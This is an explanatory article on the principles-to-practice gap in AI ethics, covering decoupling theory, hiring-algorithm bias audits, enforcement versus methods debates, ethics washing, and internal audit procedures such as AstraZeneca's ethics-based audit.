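# The gap between AI ethics principles and practice, and whether guidelines are revised to meet it

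## AI ethics guidelines and the ways practice departs from them

An AI ethics guideline is a published text that states how people should develop or use artificial intelligence, usually without the force of law. Companies, governments, universities, professional societies and campaign groups have written hundreds of them since about 2016. Most list the same few values, such as fairness, transparency and privacy. Developers often depart from these guidelines in practice, and researchers call this the principles-to-practice gap.

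### The spread of guidelines

Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019) collected every document they could find that set out ethical principles for AI. Of the 84 they found, 88% had appeared after 2016. Private companies had issued 19 and government agencies 18. The rest came from other bodies, including the Royal College of Physicians, a global federation of trade unions and the Greens in the European Parliament. The United States and the United Kingdom together accounted for more than a third, while no African or South American country had issued one of its own.

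The three researchers identified eleven principles across the 84 documents. Transparency appeared in 73 documents, justice and fairness in 68, the avoidance of harm in 60, responsibility in 60, privacy in 47 and solidarity in six. No principle appeared in all 84. The Council of Europe (2020) later published a review of 116 documents, which also had no principle common to all of them, and *Worldwide AI Ethics* (2022) covered 200.

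Counting words overstates how much the guidelines agree, though. Jobin and her co-authors found that the organisations that issued them differed on what a principle meant, why it mattered, whom or what it covered and how to carry it out. Some took fairness to mean preventing bias in a system's results, while others included the right to challenge a decision or fair access to the benefits of AI. Calls for transparency ranged from publishing source code to disclosing a system's limitations. Data protection offices and non-profit organisations were the main advocates of audits, while companies mostly proposed technical solutions. Some of the demands also conflict. Reducing bias may require larger and more varied datasets, which is hard to reconcile with giving people more control over their own data. It remained unclear which principle should take priority in such a case, or who should ensure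 compliance.

### Principles, guidelines and commitments

A principle is a general value, such as fairness, that does not by itself determine what an engineer should do in a given case. A guideline is a document that sets out principles. For example, the Montréal Declaration for Responsible AI, issued by the Université de Montréal, contains ten principles, including autonomy, solidarity, caution and environmental sustainability.

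A voluntary commitment is narrower than an ethical principle. It is an organisation's promise to act in a specific way that no law required at the time. In July 2023, for example, seven American AI companies promised the White House that they would put their systems through internal and external security testing before release. An outsider with access to the records could check whether the tests took place. Nobody can check in the same way whether a company has honoured a principle such as solidarity, because someone must first decide what solidarity requires of the company, and much of the dispute about the gap between principles and practice starts with that decision.

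### Where a gap can open

An organisation can fall short of a guideline at three points. It may adopt the guideline but set up no procedure to carry it out. It may set up a procedure that its staff do not use. Or the staff may follow the procedure faithfully and still not get the result the guideline was meant to produce.

The sociologists Meyer and Rowan (1977) used the term decoupling for this kind of gap between formal policy and daily work long before anyone wrote AI principles. Their paper, *Institutionalized Organizations*, argues that organisations keep many formal policies and programmes that have little bearing on their daily work because society expects them to. Adopting these policies brings legitimacy and resources, which improve an organisation's odds of survival whether or not the policies improve the work. But general rules fit particular cases badly, and following them strictly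 can get in the way, so organisations keep the formal structure and the daily work apart. Managers delegate to professionals and do not inspect their work closely, goals stay vague, and few people measure results. Hospitals, for example, try to ignore information on cure rates, and schools play down measures of achievement.

Decoupling can happen in good faith. Meyer and Rowan argue that people inside and outside the organisation assume everyone is doing their job properly, and that committed staff work hard behind the scenes to make things work. Decoupling therefore differs from ethics washing, which is the use of ethical language to gain reputation or avoid regulation without changing conduct. This good faith also makes a gap between policy and practice hard to find. The theory predicts that such organisations will minimise inspection and that outsiders will often accept this, so a lack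 of recorded failures is weak evidence that a policy works.

Bromley and Powell (2012), in *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk*, argued that this picture had become too narrow. Under growing pressure to be accountable, organisations increasingly do carry out their policies, but the policies may have little to do with the goal. Bromley and Powell called this means–ends decoupling, as when staff follow a procedure that does not achieve its purpose. They kept the term policy–practice decoupling for the older case in which the policy does not shape the work at all, as when a procedure is missing or unused. They expected means–ends decoupling to make internal structures ever more complex, keep organisations in permanent reform and divert resources from core goals.

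AI ethics seems prone to means–ends decoupling, in which organizations carry out policies that have little connection to their intended outcomes. In *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*, Ali, Christin and colleagues (2023) point out that this is more likely where outcomes are hard to measure and where insiders champion an outside cause, and that both conditions hold for ethics teams in technology companies. From 25 interviews, most of them with people who did AI ethics work, they concluded that policies, practices and outcomes were all decoupled from one another.

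Haack and Schoeneborn (2014), in *Is Decoupling Becoming Decoupled from Institutional Theory?*, object to using "decoupling" for both gaps because the gaps have different causes and remedies. Monitoring and sanctions can deter an organisation from adopting a policy for show, but an organisation that uses the wrong means has a technical problem that more monitoring will not solve. Frank Wijen, to whom they were responding, had gone further and argued that enforcing compliance can make the goal harder to reach. For AI guidelines, the label matters less than the practical point that a remedy for one kind of gap may not help with the other.

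The gap in industry seems to have moved from the earlier stages to the later ones. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 161 studies of people who work on AI in companies, published between 2019 and August 2025. It found that awareness had grown, responsible AI work had become more routine, and more companies had adopted toolkits and guidelines. But training and organisational support lagged, and few of the tools suited particular products or daily work. Most of this evidence is what practitioners told researchers, so it is better evidence that procedures exist than that they work. Of the 161 studies, 106 used interviews and only two ran controlled experiments.

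### A hiring model, stage by stage

Suppose a company publishes a promise to treat job applicants fairly, then builds a model that scores applications and passes the best ones to a recruiter. The company takes "fairly" to mean that the model should not put any group of applicants at a disadvantage, but it could have chosen another meaning, such as that rejected applicants may appeal. A model can satisfy one of these meanings and fail the other.

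The first gap is the lack of a procedure, which means that nobody at the company is assigned to test the model, no test is specified, and no result would stop a release. This gap could be identified from internal documents and a few interviews. It can allow harm that nobody intended. *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking System* (2026) recalls a 2018 press report that an internal Amazon recruiting tool had learned to penalise résumés containing the word "women's". A company that runs no test may never notice such a bias, and a survey of the hiring-software market from the same year found that bias testing was widely absent. A company looking for help might well have found only more guidelines. Tidjon and Khomh (2022), in *The Different Faces of AI Ethics Across the World*, collected 121 items meant to put AI principles into practice, and 26 of them were themselves guidelines.

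A company can also have a procedure that its staff don't follow. Suppose it requires a data scientist to calculate a model's impact ratio before each new version goes live. This ratio is the share of one group that the model selects, divided by the share of the group it selects most often. If the model passes 30% of men and 24% of women, the ratio for women is 0.8. An investigator could find the gap between rule and practice by comparing the list of releases with the file of test results. If twelve versions went live and only four have results, the gap is the other eight. Interviews would be less reliable, because staff may sincerely believe that someone else ran the test.

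New York City provides a real example, although its procedure is a legal duty rather than a company's own rule. Under the law, employers may not use an automated hiring tool in the city unless they ensure that it has had a bias audit and give the required notices, according to the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023). Only nineteen audits appeared in the first six months, according to *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024). Galdón-Clavell (2026), in *Applied and Filtered*, cites a 2024 study by Wright and colleagues in which only 5% of covered employers had posted an audit report. Yet employers decide for themselves whether the rule covers them, so outsiders cannot tell whether a missing audit is a breach or reflects an employer's view that it owes none. The city's own checks did not resolve this uncertainty.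 In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller called enforcement "ineffective", in part because of inaccurate compliance reviews, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

Finally, the company's staff can follow the policy exactly, running the test every time, and applicants may still not get what the company promised. Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply, half of each for lower-paid jobs and half for higher-paid ones. The model passes 300 men and 300 women, so the impact ratio is a perfect 1. But it passes 180 men and 120 women for the higher-paid jobs, and 120 men and 180 women for the lower-paid ones. Women who apply for the higher-paid jobs therefore pass at two-thirds of the men's rate.

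Galdón-Clavell audited about 497,000 pairings of candidates and vacancies from 2017 to 2022 at Barcelona's employment service, where analysts use a vendor's software to draw up shortlists for employers. Overall, men and women did equally well. In jobs with middling salaries, the shortlisting ratio for women was 0.786, just under the 0.8 that American practitioners treat as a warning sign (Spanish and EU law set no such number). For women aged 46 to 55 it was 0.77. The data included no candidates aged 55 or over, who make up 15.6% of the city's labour force. The gender gap in shortlisting shrank from 6.5 percentage points to 1.3 over the period, so a single test would soon have been out of date.

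To find such a gap, an investigator needs results broken down by job and by group, over time, and preferably a record of who was hired. Barcelona's service did not systematically record who was hired. Its analysts kept no record of the search terms they chose or why they left a candidate out, and the vendor did not disclose how its software matched people to jobs. The audit could therefore show that disparities existed, but the auditors had little means of tracing their cause. Even when a test finds a problem, the client may not act on it. Ali and colleagues cite a survey in which 80% of algorithm auditors said they had made recommendations that the client did not implement.

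Do-Ngoc and Carmel (2026), in *Beyond the principle-practice gap*, reject the assumption behind the three stages, that the principle comes first and practice then lives up to it or does not. They interviewed 14 people involved in AI systems meant to combat human trafficking, a field where people are sincerely committed to the cause. They argue that people work out what a principle means while they build, often through choices that everyone treats as technical. Developers may, for instance, take certain features of escort advertisements as signs of trafficking, though the same features occur in advertisements for consensual sex work. Similarly, if the hiring company's engineers define a good applicant as one who resembles the people it has promoted, they have settled much of the question of fairness before anyone opens the fairness policy. Fourteen interviews in one unusual field cannot show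 how common this is. One can still ask whether a company ran its test, but the objection makes it harder to treat the published text as a fixed standard.

### Two ways to close a gap

When guidelines can be revised, a company can close the gap between them and its practice by changing either one. The hiring company could rework its model until women applying for the higher-paid jobs pass at about the same rate as men. It could also replace "we treat all applicants fairly" with "we test our model before each release", which would close the gap without helping any applicant. Revisions can also widen the gap. If the company adds a promise to report results for each salary band, it will look worse at first because it has promised more and made the shortfall visible. The size of the gap is therefore a poor measure of conduct unless one also knows how the guidelines have changed.

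Guidelines can also change practice. Drawing on research into corporate social and environmental policies, Haack and Schoeneborn argue that managers who publicly promise improvement become "morally entrapped" because critics can then hold them to their promises, and their conduct may come to match. They add that dialogue with critics can lead firms to revise their goals. Meyer and Rowan were less favourable towards promises of reform, since an organisation that promises a proper structure in the future admits that its present one is deficient. Neither argument was about AI companies, and evidence is needed to establish whether either applies to them.

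Researchers disagree about why the gap persists and what would narrow it. Some blame a lack of enforcement, arguing that a developer who loses nothing by ignoring a guideline will ignore it when it becomes inconvenient. Others think many developers would comply if they could, but lack methods for turning a word like "fairness" into decisions about data and design. A third group points to how companies work: the people responsible for ethics often lack the power to delay a product, while their colleagues are rewarded for shipping it. A fourth group faults the guidelines themselves and argues that they should be revised continually as the technology, and what people know about its effects, change.

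## The view that principles without enforcement cannot bind developers

People who blame the gap on a lack of enforcement can still believe that developers are sincere. Suppose two companies are about to release rival products, and a thorough safety test would delay either one. If both test, each earns $3 million. If only one tests, its rival reaches customers first and earns $4 million, while the company that tested earns $1 million. If neither tests, customers trust both products less, and each company earns $2 million. Whatever its rival does, a company earns $1 million more by skipping the test. So both skip it, and each earns less than if both had tested.

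Signing a guideline doesn't change these figures, but a fine would. Once the expected fine for skipping the test exceeds $1 million, testing pays better whatever the rival does. The expected fine is the fine multiplied by the chance that a regulator catches the company, so a regulator that catches one violation in ten would have to set the fine above $10 million. *The Tragedy of the AI Commons* (2020) analyses adherence to AI ethics guidelines as a situation of this kind, known as a social dilemma. It focuses more on what would get developers to cooperate than on the content of the principles.

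*The Ethics of AI Ethics* compared 21 major guidelines (Hagendorff, 2019), and its journal version covered 22 (Hagendorff, 2020). Developers who ignore these guidelines may lose some reputation or be excluded from a professional body, but Hagendorff considers both threats weak. Accountability, privacy and fairness each appeared in 17 of the 21 texts. Only two mentioned protection for whistleblowers, although employees are often the only people who know that their company has broken its own rules. Hagendorff thinks weak enforcement is part of what makes ethics attractive to companies, because they can publish a commitment to suggest to legislators that no law is needed.

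### Mittelstadt's comparison with medicine

Many AI guidelines resemble the four classic principles of medical ethics, which are to do good, avoid harm, respect the patient's autonomy and act justly. Those principles have shaped medical practice, but *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI* (Mittelstadt, 2019) argues that similar ones may not shape AI in the same way. Unlike medicine, Mittelstadt argues, AI development lacks common aims, a professional history, proven methods for applying principles, and legal and professional accountability.

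Mittelstadt uses "common aims" to mean that doctors and patients both want the patient to get well, even when they disagree about treatment. The law and professional codes reinforce this with fiduciary duties, which oblige a professional to put the client's interests first. AI developers have no equivalent of a patient, and in private companies their main duty is to shareholders. Mittelstadt argues that strict regulation stops hospitals and drug companies from sacrificing patients to budgets or profit. The premise that AI development lacks medicine's common aims and duties still holds in 2026. A job applicant scored by a hiring model, for example, is not the customer of the company that built it. The European Union has since passed its AI Act. *How Can We Know if You are Serious?* (Biddle, Nelson and Olugbade, 2025) explains that the Act bans systems that pose an unacceptable risk and requires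 assessments before high-risk systems reach the market. But the Act does not make a developer put an applicant's interests ahead of its own.

Medicine also has a long professional history. The American Medical Association's first code, in 1847, dealt only with professional conduct and took a paternalistic view of patients, and later versions gave more weight to patients' autonomy. Scandals drove much of the change. The Nuremberg Code of 1947 followed Nazi experiments on prisoners, and the Belmont Report of 1978 followed the Tuskegee study, in which American researchers left Black men with syphilis untreated. AI developers come from many disciplines and may never see the people their systems harm. Mittelstadt found the codes of their two largest professional associations, the ACM and the IEEE, short and theoretical compared with medicine's.

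The claim that AI development lacks a professional history is slightly less true than it was. Deng and colleagues found that responsible AI work has become more routine inside companies, but the field is still far from being a profession with a shared idea of what counts as negligence. Medicine also gives limited support to the idea that a professional history and norms are enough, since American doctors had had a code of ethics for well over a century when the Tuskegee study became a scandal. Part of the remedy was a statute, the National Research Act of 1974.

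The lack of proven methods is harder to judge. Mittelstadt writes that doctors in a hospital rarely refer explicitly to high-level principles when they decide on treatment. Ethics committees, licensing boards and earlier cases have already turned those principles into policies and precedents. An AI team that starts from "fairness" must choose a norm and then a technical requirement, and justify each choice separately, because agreeing on the principle does not settle either one. Developers now have plenty of tools for this work, but it is much less certain that the tools achieve their purpose, since Deng and colleagues found hardly any controlled experiments. The premise therefore still holds in 2026 if it is read as a claim about proven methods rather than methods in general.

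The premise about accountability has changed most. A negligent doctor can be sued for malpractice or lose their licence, whereas the ACM and the IEEE can at most expel a member, who can go on writing software. Mittelstadt also cites a meta-analysis in which codes of ethics affected behaviour only when organisations enforced them and made them part of their culture. In 2019 little law besides data protection applied to AI as such. Developers now face some legal accountability under the AI Act and laws such as New York City's rule on hiring tools, even if the city enforces its rule poorly. Professional accountability has changed less. Mittelstadt proposed licensing the developers of high-risk systems, such as police facial recognition, but AI developers in general still need no licence.

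The comparison shows that principles in AI lack the support they have in medicine. The view's supporters sometimes conclude more than this, but the comparison does not show that principles need all of that support to have any effect. A strict law would also supply only accountability, not a common aim or a method that works. Mittelstadt's own recommendations reflect this by including, besides licensing, case studies of AI products in use and an ethics of companies as well as of individual developers.

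### Munn's three charges

Munn (2022), in *The uselessness of AI ethics*, went further and argued that ethical principles for AI are meaningless, isolated and toothless.

Munn calls the principles meaningless because a company can define them to suit what it already plans to do. Under the Montréal Declaration, for example, AI should promote the well-being of all sentient creatures. Computing helps people communicate and trade, but it also adds to carbon emissions, so it can benefit some creatures while harming others. "Sustainability" is vague enough that the oil and gas industry uses it to promote its use of AI. A company can therefore claim to follow such a principle without changing its products.

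Defenders of guidelines reply that a vague principle can still guide developers. People who disagree about the definition of privacy still agree on many violations of it, and a guideline can build on existing law or adopt the strictest definition in use. Some vagueness is also unavoidable. If a trait is more common in one group than in another, a model that predicts it imperfectly cannot satisfy every reasonable measure of fairness at once. The right measure may depend on the use, so it is better for a general text to name the value and require developers to choose a measure, apply it and tell people which one they chose. One set of guidelines has more than 70 detailed requirements beneath its seven principles. For instance, it suggests that accuracy may matter more than explainability in healthcare, while the police need to be able to explain their decisions.

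This is a good answer to the charge that principles are meaningless. A principle can tell a conscientious engineer what to look for even when it does not give the answer. But disclosure offers less protection to people who have no choice about the product. A customer who dislikes a company's definition of fairness can buy from someone else, whereas a job applicant usually cannot choose which software the employer uses.

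The charge that principles are isolated is about the industry around them. Munn describes sexism and racism in technology companies, and computing degrees that barely teach ethics. In one survey of more than 200 women with long experience in Silicon Valley, 60% reported unwanted sexual advances. Munn also cites interviews at five companies developing AI, where everyone agreed that ethics mattered but nobody said their development practices took it into account. Those interviews predate 2022, and a later review by Deng and colleagues suggests that fewer companies would give that answer now. Defenders point out that some guidelines tell organisations to build an ethical culture and to consult the people their systems affect. But a company with a bad culture has little reason to follow an instruction to improve it.

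Munn uses "toothless" to mean that breaking a principle has no consequences and that the principles rarely challenge how a company makes its money. Ben Green likewise calls technology ethics "vague and toothless" in *Technology Ethics in Action* (2021), a special issue of the *Journal of Social Computing*. The usual defence is that the guidelines are not at fault, because a text cannot enforce itself and enforcement can come from elsewhere. A company might make a legally binding announcement that it follows a particular guideline, which would make it liable if it did not. Or it might certify its own compliance, as many manufacturers do when they put the European CE mark on a product. The CE mark is a poor example for this defence, though, because the law requires it and authorities can take falsely marked products off the market. Anyone who makes either suggestion in effect accepts Munn's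 point that the text needs a penalty behind it.

Guidelines may also help prepare for legislation by settling terms and producing standards that legislators later make binding. In the European Union, for example, an expert group appointed by the European Commission published ethics guidelines in 2019, and the preamble to the AI Act, passed in 2024, refers to them. Munn notes that a member of the group had called those guidelines "lukewarm" and "deliberately vague". This sequence disproves the critics' strongest claim, that ethics guidelines prevent regulation, but it does not show whether the guidelines brought the law forward or delayed it by several years.

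Finally, Munn argues that principles are harmful as well as ineffective, because they use up money and expertise that could go to better work. He would put the effort into broader questions of justice and power, and into narrower tasks such as auditing systems and documenting datasets, backed by lawsuits, fines or bans. Defenders reply that guidelines already include much of this, such as audits and transparency. This reply is weak because nobody disputes what the guidelines contain. A stronger objection is that Munn assumes a fixed supply of effort and gives no evidence that the people who write guidelines would otherwise audit systems.

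### Telling ethics washing from sincere failure

Critics of voluntary guidelines often accuse companies of ethics washing. Wagner (2018), in *Ethics as an escape from regulation*, applied the term to companies and policymakers who habitually treat ethics as the easy alternative to government regulation. His example was a member of Google DeepMind's ethics team who stressed on a conference panel how ethically the company behaved. She blamed the British government for DeepMind having received the health data of 1.6 million people without a legal basis. Bietti (2020), in *From Ethics Washing to Ethics Bashing*, also ties the term to deregulation, self-regulation and shallow appearances of ethical behaviour. Her later version, in *Technology Ethics in Action*, extends it to companies that hire philosophers but give them little power, or that fund work on fair algorithms while cutting research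 into the wider effects of those systems.

Most of these accounts suggest a motive, which outsiders can rarely observe. Biddle and his co-authors therefore define ethics washing by behaviour alone, as advertising a commitment to ethics and not acting accordingly. This definition makes the charge easier to test, but it also covers companies that tried hard and failed, which need a different remedy from those that are pretending.

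What a company gave its staff to work with is some evidence of its motive. *AI Washing and the Erosion of Digital Legitimacy* (2026) gives the example of an ethics pledge with no policy, board or audits behind it, and it is hard to see how a company could expect such a pledge to work. Biddle and colleagues suggest asking about an ethics office's budget and staff, whether it can refuse a project and whether it has ever done so. A company that meant well should also react when it learns that it has failed. If its fairness test misses a bias, it can fix the test or stop advertising the model as fair, and doing neither would be evidence that it did not mean well.

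A company's lobbying can also indicate whether its promises are sincere. In the example of the two companies, a company that sincerely wants to test would gain from a law requiring both to do so. If it campaigns against a law requiring what it has already promised, it should explain why, although it may have honest objections to the drafting.

Even with such evidence, many cases will be mixed. Biddle and his co-authors describe an ethics office that has real power and uses it, except when a deadline is close and managers release a system without review. Everyone involved may believe the system is safe. Biddle and his co-authors would still call this ethics washing if it happened often enough, but a sociologist might equally call it decoupling in good faith.

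Critics most often cite the case of Google's external advisory council on AI. Google announced the council on March 26, 2019, to advise it on applying its AI principles. Members were unpaid, were to meet four times a year and could only make recommendations. Google dissolved the council after nine days amid criticism of its membership, including a petition in which more than 2,500 employees demanded the removal of one member who had opposed LGBT rights. The council's design supports the charge of ethics washing, since Google's developers would have been free to ignore its advice. But it closed before giving any, so nobody knows whether developers would have ignored it.

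Wagner proposes six criteria for judging a framework before anything goes wrong. It should involve outsiders early and regularly, allow independent oversight, explain its decisions, justify its choice of values, avoid replacing fundamental rights, and state what happens when its commitments conflict with the law. These criteria would expose many empty frameworks, but none of them requires a penalty, so a framework could meet all six and still fail to restrain a company that decided to ignore it.

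Bietti warns against the opposite mistake, which she calls ethics bashing. Critics who see companies misuse ethics may conclude that moral philosophy is itself a public relations exercise, or an alternative to law and politics. But whether a company may fire a researcher, or a government should ban facial recognition, is a moral question no matter who answers it. Supporters of enforcement also need ethics to decide which rules should carry a fine. Bietti considers corporate ethics programmes largely wrong on moral grounds. She defends ethics as a form of inquiry, and her argument does not challenge the claim that voluntary principles fail to bind developers.

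This view also risks treating all companies alike. Taylor and Dencik (2020), in *Constructing Commercial Data Ethics*, interviewed people in industry, activists and scholars and found considerable variation in how firms use ethics. Harcourt (2026), in *Ethics-washing and Us-washing*, rejects ethics washing but adds that blaming AI can be a way for people to excuse themselves, including as consumers. The profit that tempts a developer to ignore a principle comes from customers.

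### What the view predicts

If this view is right, voluntary principles should not change a developer's conduct when following them would reduce its profit. They may still change conduct when compliance costs little or helps sell the product. So a company that adopts a free fairness tool does not count against the view, but one that delays a profitable release because of its own principles might.

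Hagendorff's findings fit this prediction. He saw great progress on techniques for privacy, fairness and explainability, but very little on diversity, the protection of whistleblowers or the hidden social and environmental harms of AI. However, engineers could find technical solutions in the areas that progressed, so a lack of methods elsewhere could also explain the pattern.

Project Maven is a harder case for the view. In 2018 journalists revealed that Google was helping the US Department of Defense to analyse drone footage, work that could have led to billions of dollars in further contracts. Google withdrew after employees protested. Hagendorff accepts that the protesters had genuine ethical motives, but adds that the threat to Google's reputation was economic. That may be correct, but if every act of restraint counts as protecting profit, whatever the company gives up, no evidence could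 count against the view. A fair test has to identify beforehand what the company would give up, such as a contract or an earlier release date, and then look at what it does.

Mittelstadt writes that a threat to a company's reputation matters only while the public remembers the issue. This implies that a company will keep an expensive promise while people are watching and drop or weaken it later. The view also implies that attaching a serious penalty to existing guidelines would change what developers do, even if the wording and the available tools stayed the same. Someone who thinks that developers mainly lack methods would expect the penalty to produce more paperwork but little change in the systems.

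## The view that principles fail for lack of methods to apply them

A fine can make a company want to follow a principle, but its engineers may still not know how. Suppose a manager asks them to make the hiring model "transparent". They could publish its code, tell applicants that software scored them, or explain each rejection. These are different tasks, and the engineers may not know how to do the last one. People who blame the gap on a lack of methods think many developers accept the principles and would apply them if someone showed them how. Zhou and Chen, in *AI Ethics*, divide the work into identifying principles, turning them into standards and procedures, and checking real systems against them. They argue that most of the effort has gone into the first step, with many organisations publishing much the same list.

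### Many tools, few of them usable

In *From What to How*, Morley, Floridi and colleagues (2019) looked for methods that developers could already use. They made a grid of five principles and seven stages of development. The principles were doing good, avoiding harm, autonomy, justice and explicability (roughly, that people can understand a system and hold someone responsible for it). The stages were the business case, design, data collection, building, testing, deployment and monitoring. They checked more than 1,000 search results and reviewed 425 sources to see which of the 35 boxes they could fill.

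The row for avoiding harm had tools in every box of the grid. A developer could start from a set of privacy principles, use a program that strips out personal data the system doesn't need, train the model to resist manipulated inputs, and finish with a privacy audit after launch. But nearly all the tools for doing good belonged to the planning stages, and few tools of any kind dealt with deployment. The largest cluster was statistical techniques for explaining the outputs of a finished model. Morley and her co-authors suspect that explanation attracted so much work because it looks like a problem that mathematics can solve. Most of the tools came with little help on how to use them, and even the free code libraries took a lot of skill to use.

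Munn treats interviews at AI companies as a sign that the industry ignores ethics. Morley and colleagues cite similar interviews, with developers whose employers had given them no tools for ethics, but take them to mean that the tools in research papers had not reached companies. The interviews fit both readings, since a company that cares little about ethics won't provide tools for it either.

Asking developers what they lack might help to separate the two. Morley, Kinsey and colleagues (2021), in *Operationalising AI ethics*, surveyed 54 people who work on AI and interviewed six more in the UK. In the survey, 91% called ethical design very important. One interviewee said that people wanted to do the right thing but "we just don't know what that is or how to do it". The shortage was worst for practical help. Only 13% had used design specifications that include ethical requirements, while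 28% said they would find them useful. For codes of conduct, the figures were closer, at 20% and 24%.

These answers support the view only in part. If a lack of specifications were the main thing holding developers back, more than 28% would probably want them. Many respondents also understood ethics narrowly, as data protection, and the researchers concluded that respondents acted on principles mainly because of the law. Fewer than two-thirds felt confident that they knew whom to approach with a concern, that anyone would listen, or that they had enough time to think about ethics, and a better tool would not fix any of that. The survey was small and recruited people through social media and mailing lists, so it probably overstates how much the average developer cares about ethics.

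Camacho Ibáñez and Villas Olmeda (2022) also don't seem to think that methods are enough. For *Operationalising AI ethics*, they held 22 interviews and two focus groups about how companies in Spain apply guidelines on matters such as privacy, explainability and fairness. They found many practices already in use. Some of their recommendations are about methods, such as training staff and considering an algorithm's whole life cycle, but they also call for regulation of specific sectors and a change in company culture.

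### Ethics as a service

*Ethics as a service* (Morley, Elhalal and colleagues, 2021) argues that a tool for applying ethics principles can be too flexible or too strict. Developers using an overly flexible tool can pick whichever definition of fairness their model already meets, while an overly strict one imposes the same definition on a school and a hospital. The paper draws on cloud computing for a middle way. A cloud customer can rent bare servers and manage everything on them, or rent finished software and change almost nothing. The middle option is to rent a platform, where the supplier runs the underlying systems and the customer builds on top.

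The platform is the model for dividing ethical work between an independent board and the company. The board writes an ethical code together with people whom the company's systems may affect, and reviews it periodically, perhaps once a year. It also evaluates tools and lists those it approves. The company's staff decide what each principle means for their product, choose tools from the list, and publish a record of who made each decision, when and why. They review the product when deciding whether to build it, while building it and after it goes into use. The board audits both the product and the company's conduct. In the hiring company, the board might approve four measures of fairness and leave the engineers to choose one and defend their choice in public.

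The paper acknowledges that nobody yet knew whether this would work. Digital Catapult, a British innovation centre that employed three of its authors, was trying out part of it with start-ups. A harder problem is why a company would agree to a process that is supposed to include a way to shut down any system that breaches the code. A company that found ethics expensive would have good reason to refuse such a board, though one that lacked only know-how might welcome it.

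### An internal audit, stage by stage

*Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (Raji et al., 2020) sets out an audit procedure in enough detail for a company to follow. Before a system is launched, the company's own auditors, who did not build it, check it against the company's principles. Much of the procedure comes from older industries, such as medical devices, where American law requires manufacturers to document each stage of a design.

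| Stage | What the auditors do | Records |
|---|---|---|
| Scoping | Confirm the principles and the intended use, and ask whom the system could harm | The product team's statement of principles and product requirements; the auditors' ethical review and social impact assessment |
| Mapping | Find out who built what, interview them and start listing possible failures | A map of the people involved, interview notes and the list of failures |
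| Collecting documents | Check that the team has documented its data and model | The team's datasheet and model card; the auditors' checklist |
| Testing | Try to make the system fail, then rank each risk by likelihood and severity | Test results and a risk chart |
| Reflection | Compare the results with the principles and agree repairs with the engineers | A joint plan to reduce the risks, a file on the system's design history and a final report |

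The paper applies this to two invented projects. One is a photo booth that takes the picture when the customer smiles. It looks harmless, but listing the possible failures shows that it might exclude some people, such as autistic people who express emotion differently. The engineers could retrain the model on more varied photographs or leave the automatic trigger off by default. The other project is a tool that screens for child abuse. A false alarm could separate a family, and a missed case could leave a child injured or dead, so the audit might end with the company cancelling the work.

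Invented projects show that a company could follow the procedure, but not that doing so makes systems better. The procedure also sets no threshold for passing, so if the smile detector works less well for some groups, engineers can't tell from it how large a difference is acceptable. Raji and colleagues hope that the field will develop thresholds like those in safety engineering, which define how much risk is tolerable. They concede that internal auditors share an interest with the company they audit, and that in other industries such audits are only one check among several.

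### Transparency in the photo booth

The photo booth can also illustrate how to make a principle testable. Suppose the company has promised that its AI will be transparent. That promise is too vague for an auditor to check. The grid in *From What to How* breaks explicability into smaller requirements. One is traceability, which means that developers document the data and processes behind a system's decisions.

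The internal audit uses datasheets and model cards for this. A datasheet describes how the data was collected and whom it covers. A model card describes how a team built a model, what the model is for and how well it works for different groups of people. The company could turn its promise into a requirement that no smile detector goes live without a datasheet and a model card that reports accuracy by age group.

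An auditor first checks that both documents exist, then checks whether they are accurate. Raji and colleagues base their example on CelebA, a real collection of celebrity photographs in which only about 22% of the faces belong to people over 46. That gives the auditor a reason to test older faces. Suppose the model card gives a smile detection rate of 95% for every age group. The auditor runs the model on 200 photographs of smiling people over 46, and it detects 160, or 80%. The card is wrong, so the product fails the requirement, and the engineers have to correct the card before launch.

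Another auditor could repeat this test and get the same answer, which is better than arguing about the word "transparent". But the test covers only part of what people may want from transparency. A card that reported 80% for older customers would pass, even though the booth would work badly for them. Customers will also never read a model card, so if the aim is to let them control what a machine does with their faces, the booth's screen needs to show a notice and ask for permission. The company has to decide which of these aims it meant by "transparent" before it can write a test.

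### AstraZeneca's audit

Ethics-based auditing means checking an organisation's conduct or systems against ethical principles. For *Operationalising AI governance through ethics-based auditing* (2022), Mökander and Floridi spent a year observing AstraZeneca, a drug company with about 76,000 employees, as it prepared for and went through such an audit. The company published five principles for data and AI in November 2020. It then wrote an online handbook, which it kept updating, and a compliance document that broke the principles into more concrete statements. It also set up an internal advice service and a board to review high-risk uses of AI.

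In late 2021 AstraZeneca hired a professional services firm to check whether its staff were following the principles. The auditors looked at governance across the company and then at selected projects, interviewing decision-makers and reading sample documents. They asked open questions, such as what evidence could show that a system was fair, rather than using a yes-or-no checklist, which can turn into box-ticking. The audit took 14 weeks and about 2,000 hours of work, or roughly one person's working year. That was easily manageable for AstraZeneca but might be too much for a start-up.

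The auditors did not examine code, datasets or the outputs of models. One employee complained that the discussion was all about assumptions and documentation: "I don't see what this has to do with AI?" An audit like this can show that a procedure is missing or that staff ignore it, but not that patients get unfair results even when staff follow it.

Even a limited audit ran into trouble over what counted as AI. One manager insisted that their team did only standard statistics, not AI. The handbook addressed such disputes with examples, excluding a routine statistical test during data analysis but including an automated test that helped assign patients to groups in a clinical trial. Because the company had no full inventory of its AI systems, the auditors relied on the business to pick the projects to examine, which could have let a team hide a bad project. In one case, staff could not answer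 questions about a system's training data because an outside partner would not share the data. About a year after AstraZeneca published its principles, parts of the company still hadn't heard of the compliance document.

Mökander and Floridi conclude that the main difficulties were the familiar ones of corporate governance. This counts against the idea that methods are the main thing missing. Even with a perfect test for fairness, AstraZeneca would still have had to find its AI systems and get data from its partners. Managers did start talking to their teams about the principles once they knew auditors were coming, but that sounds more like the pressure of an inspection than the benefit of a new method. The study did not measure whether any AI system changed, and AstraZeneca funded Mökander's doctorate.

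### Management systems and their cycle of correction

A management system is a set of policies, responsibilities and checks that a company keeps running, whereas an audit ends. The main international standard for AI management systems is ISO/IEC 42001, which two global standards bodies published in 2023. It covers "establishing, implementing, maintaining and continually improving" such a system, according to Netherlands Standards' *NEN-EN-ISO/IEC 42001:2026* (2026). NovelVista, a company that sells training in the standard, describes its structure as a cycle of planning, doing, checking and acting, which the older standard for information security also uses.

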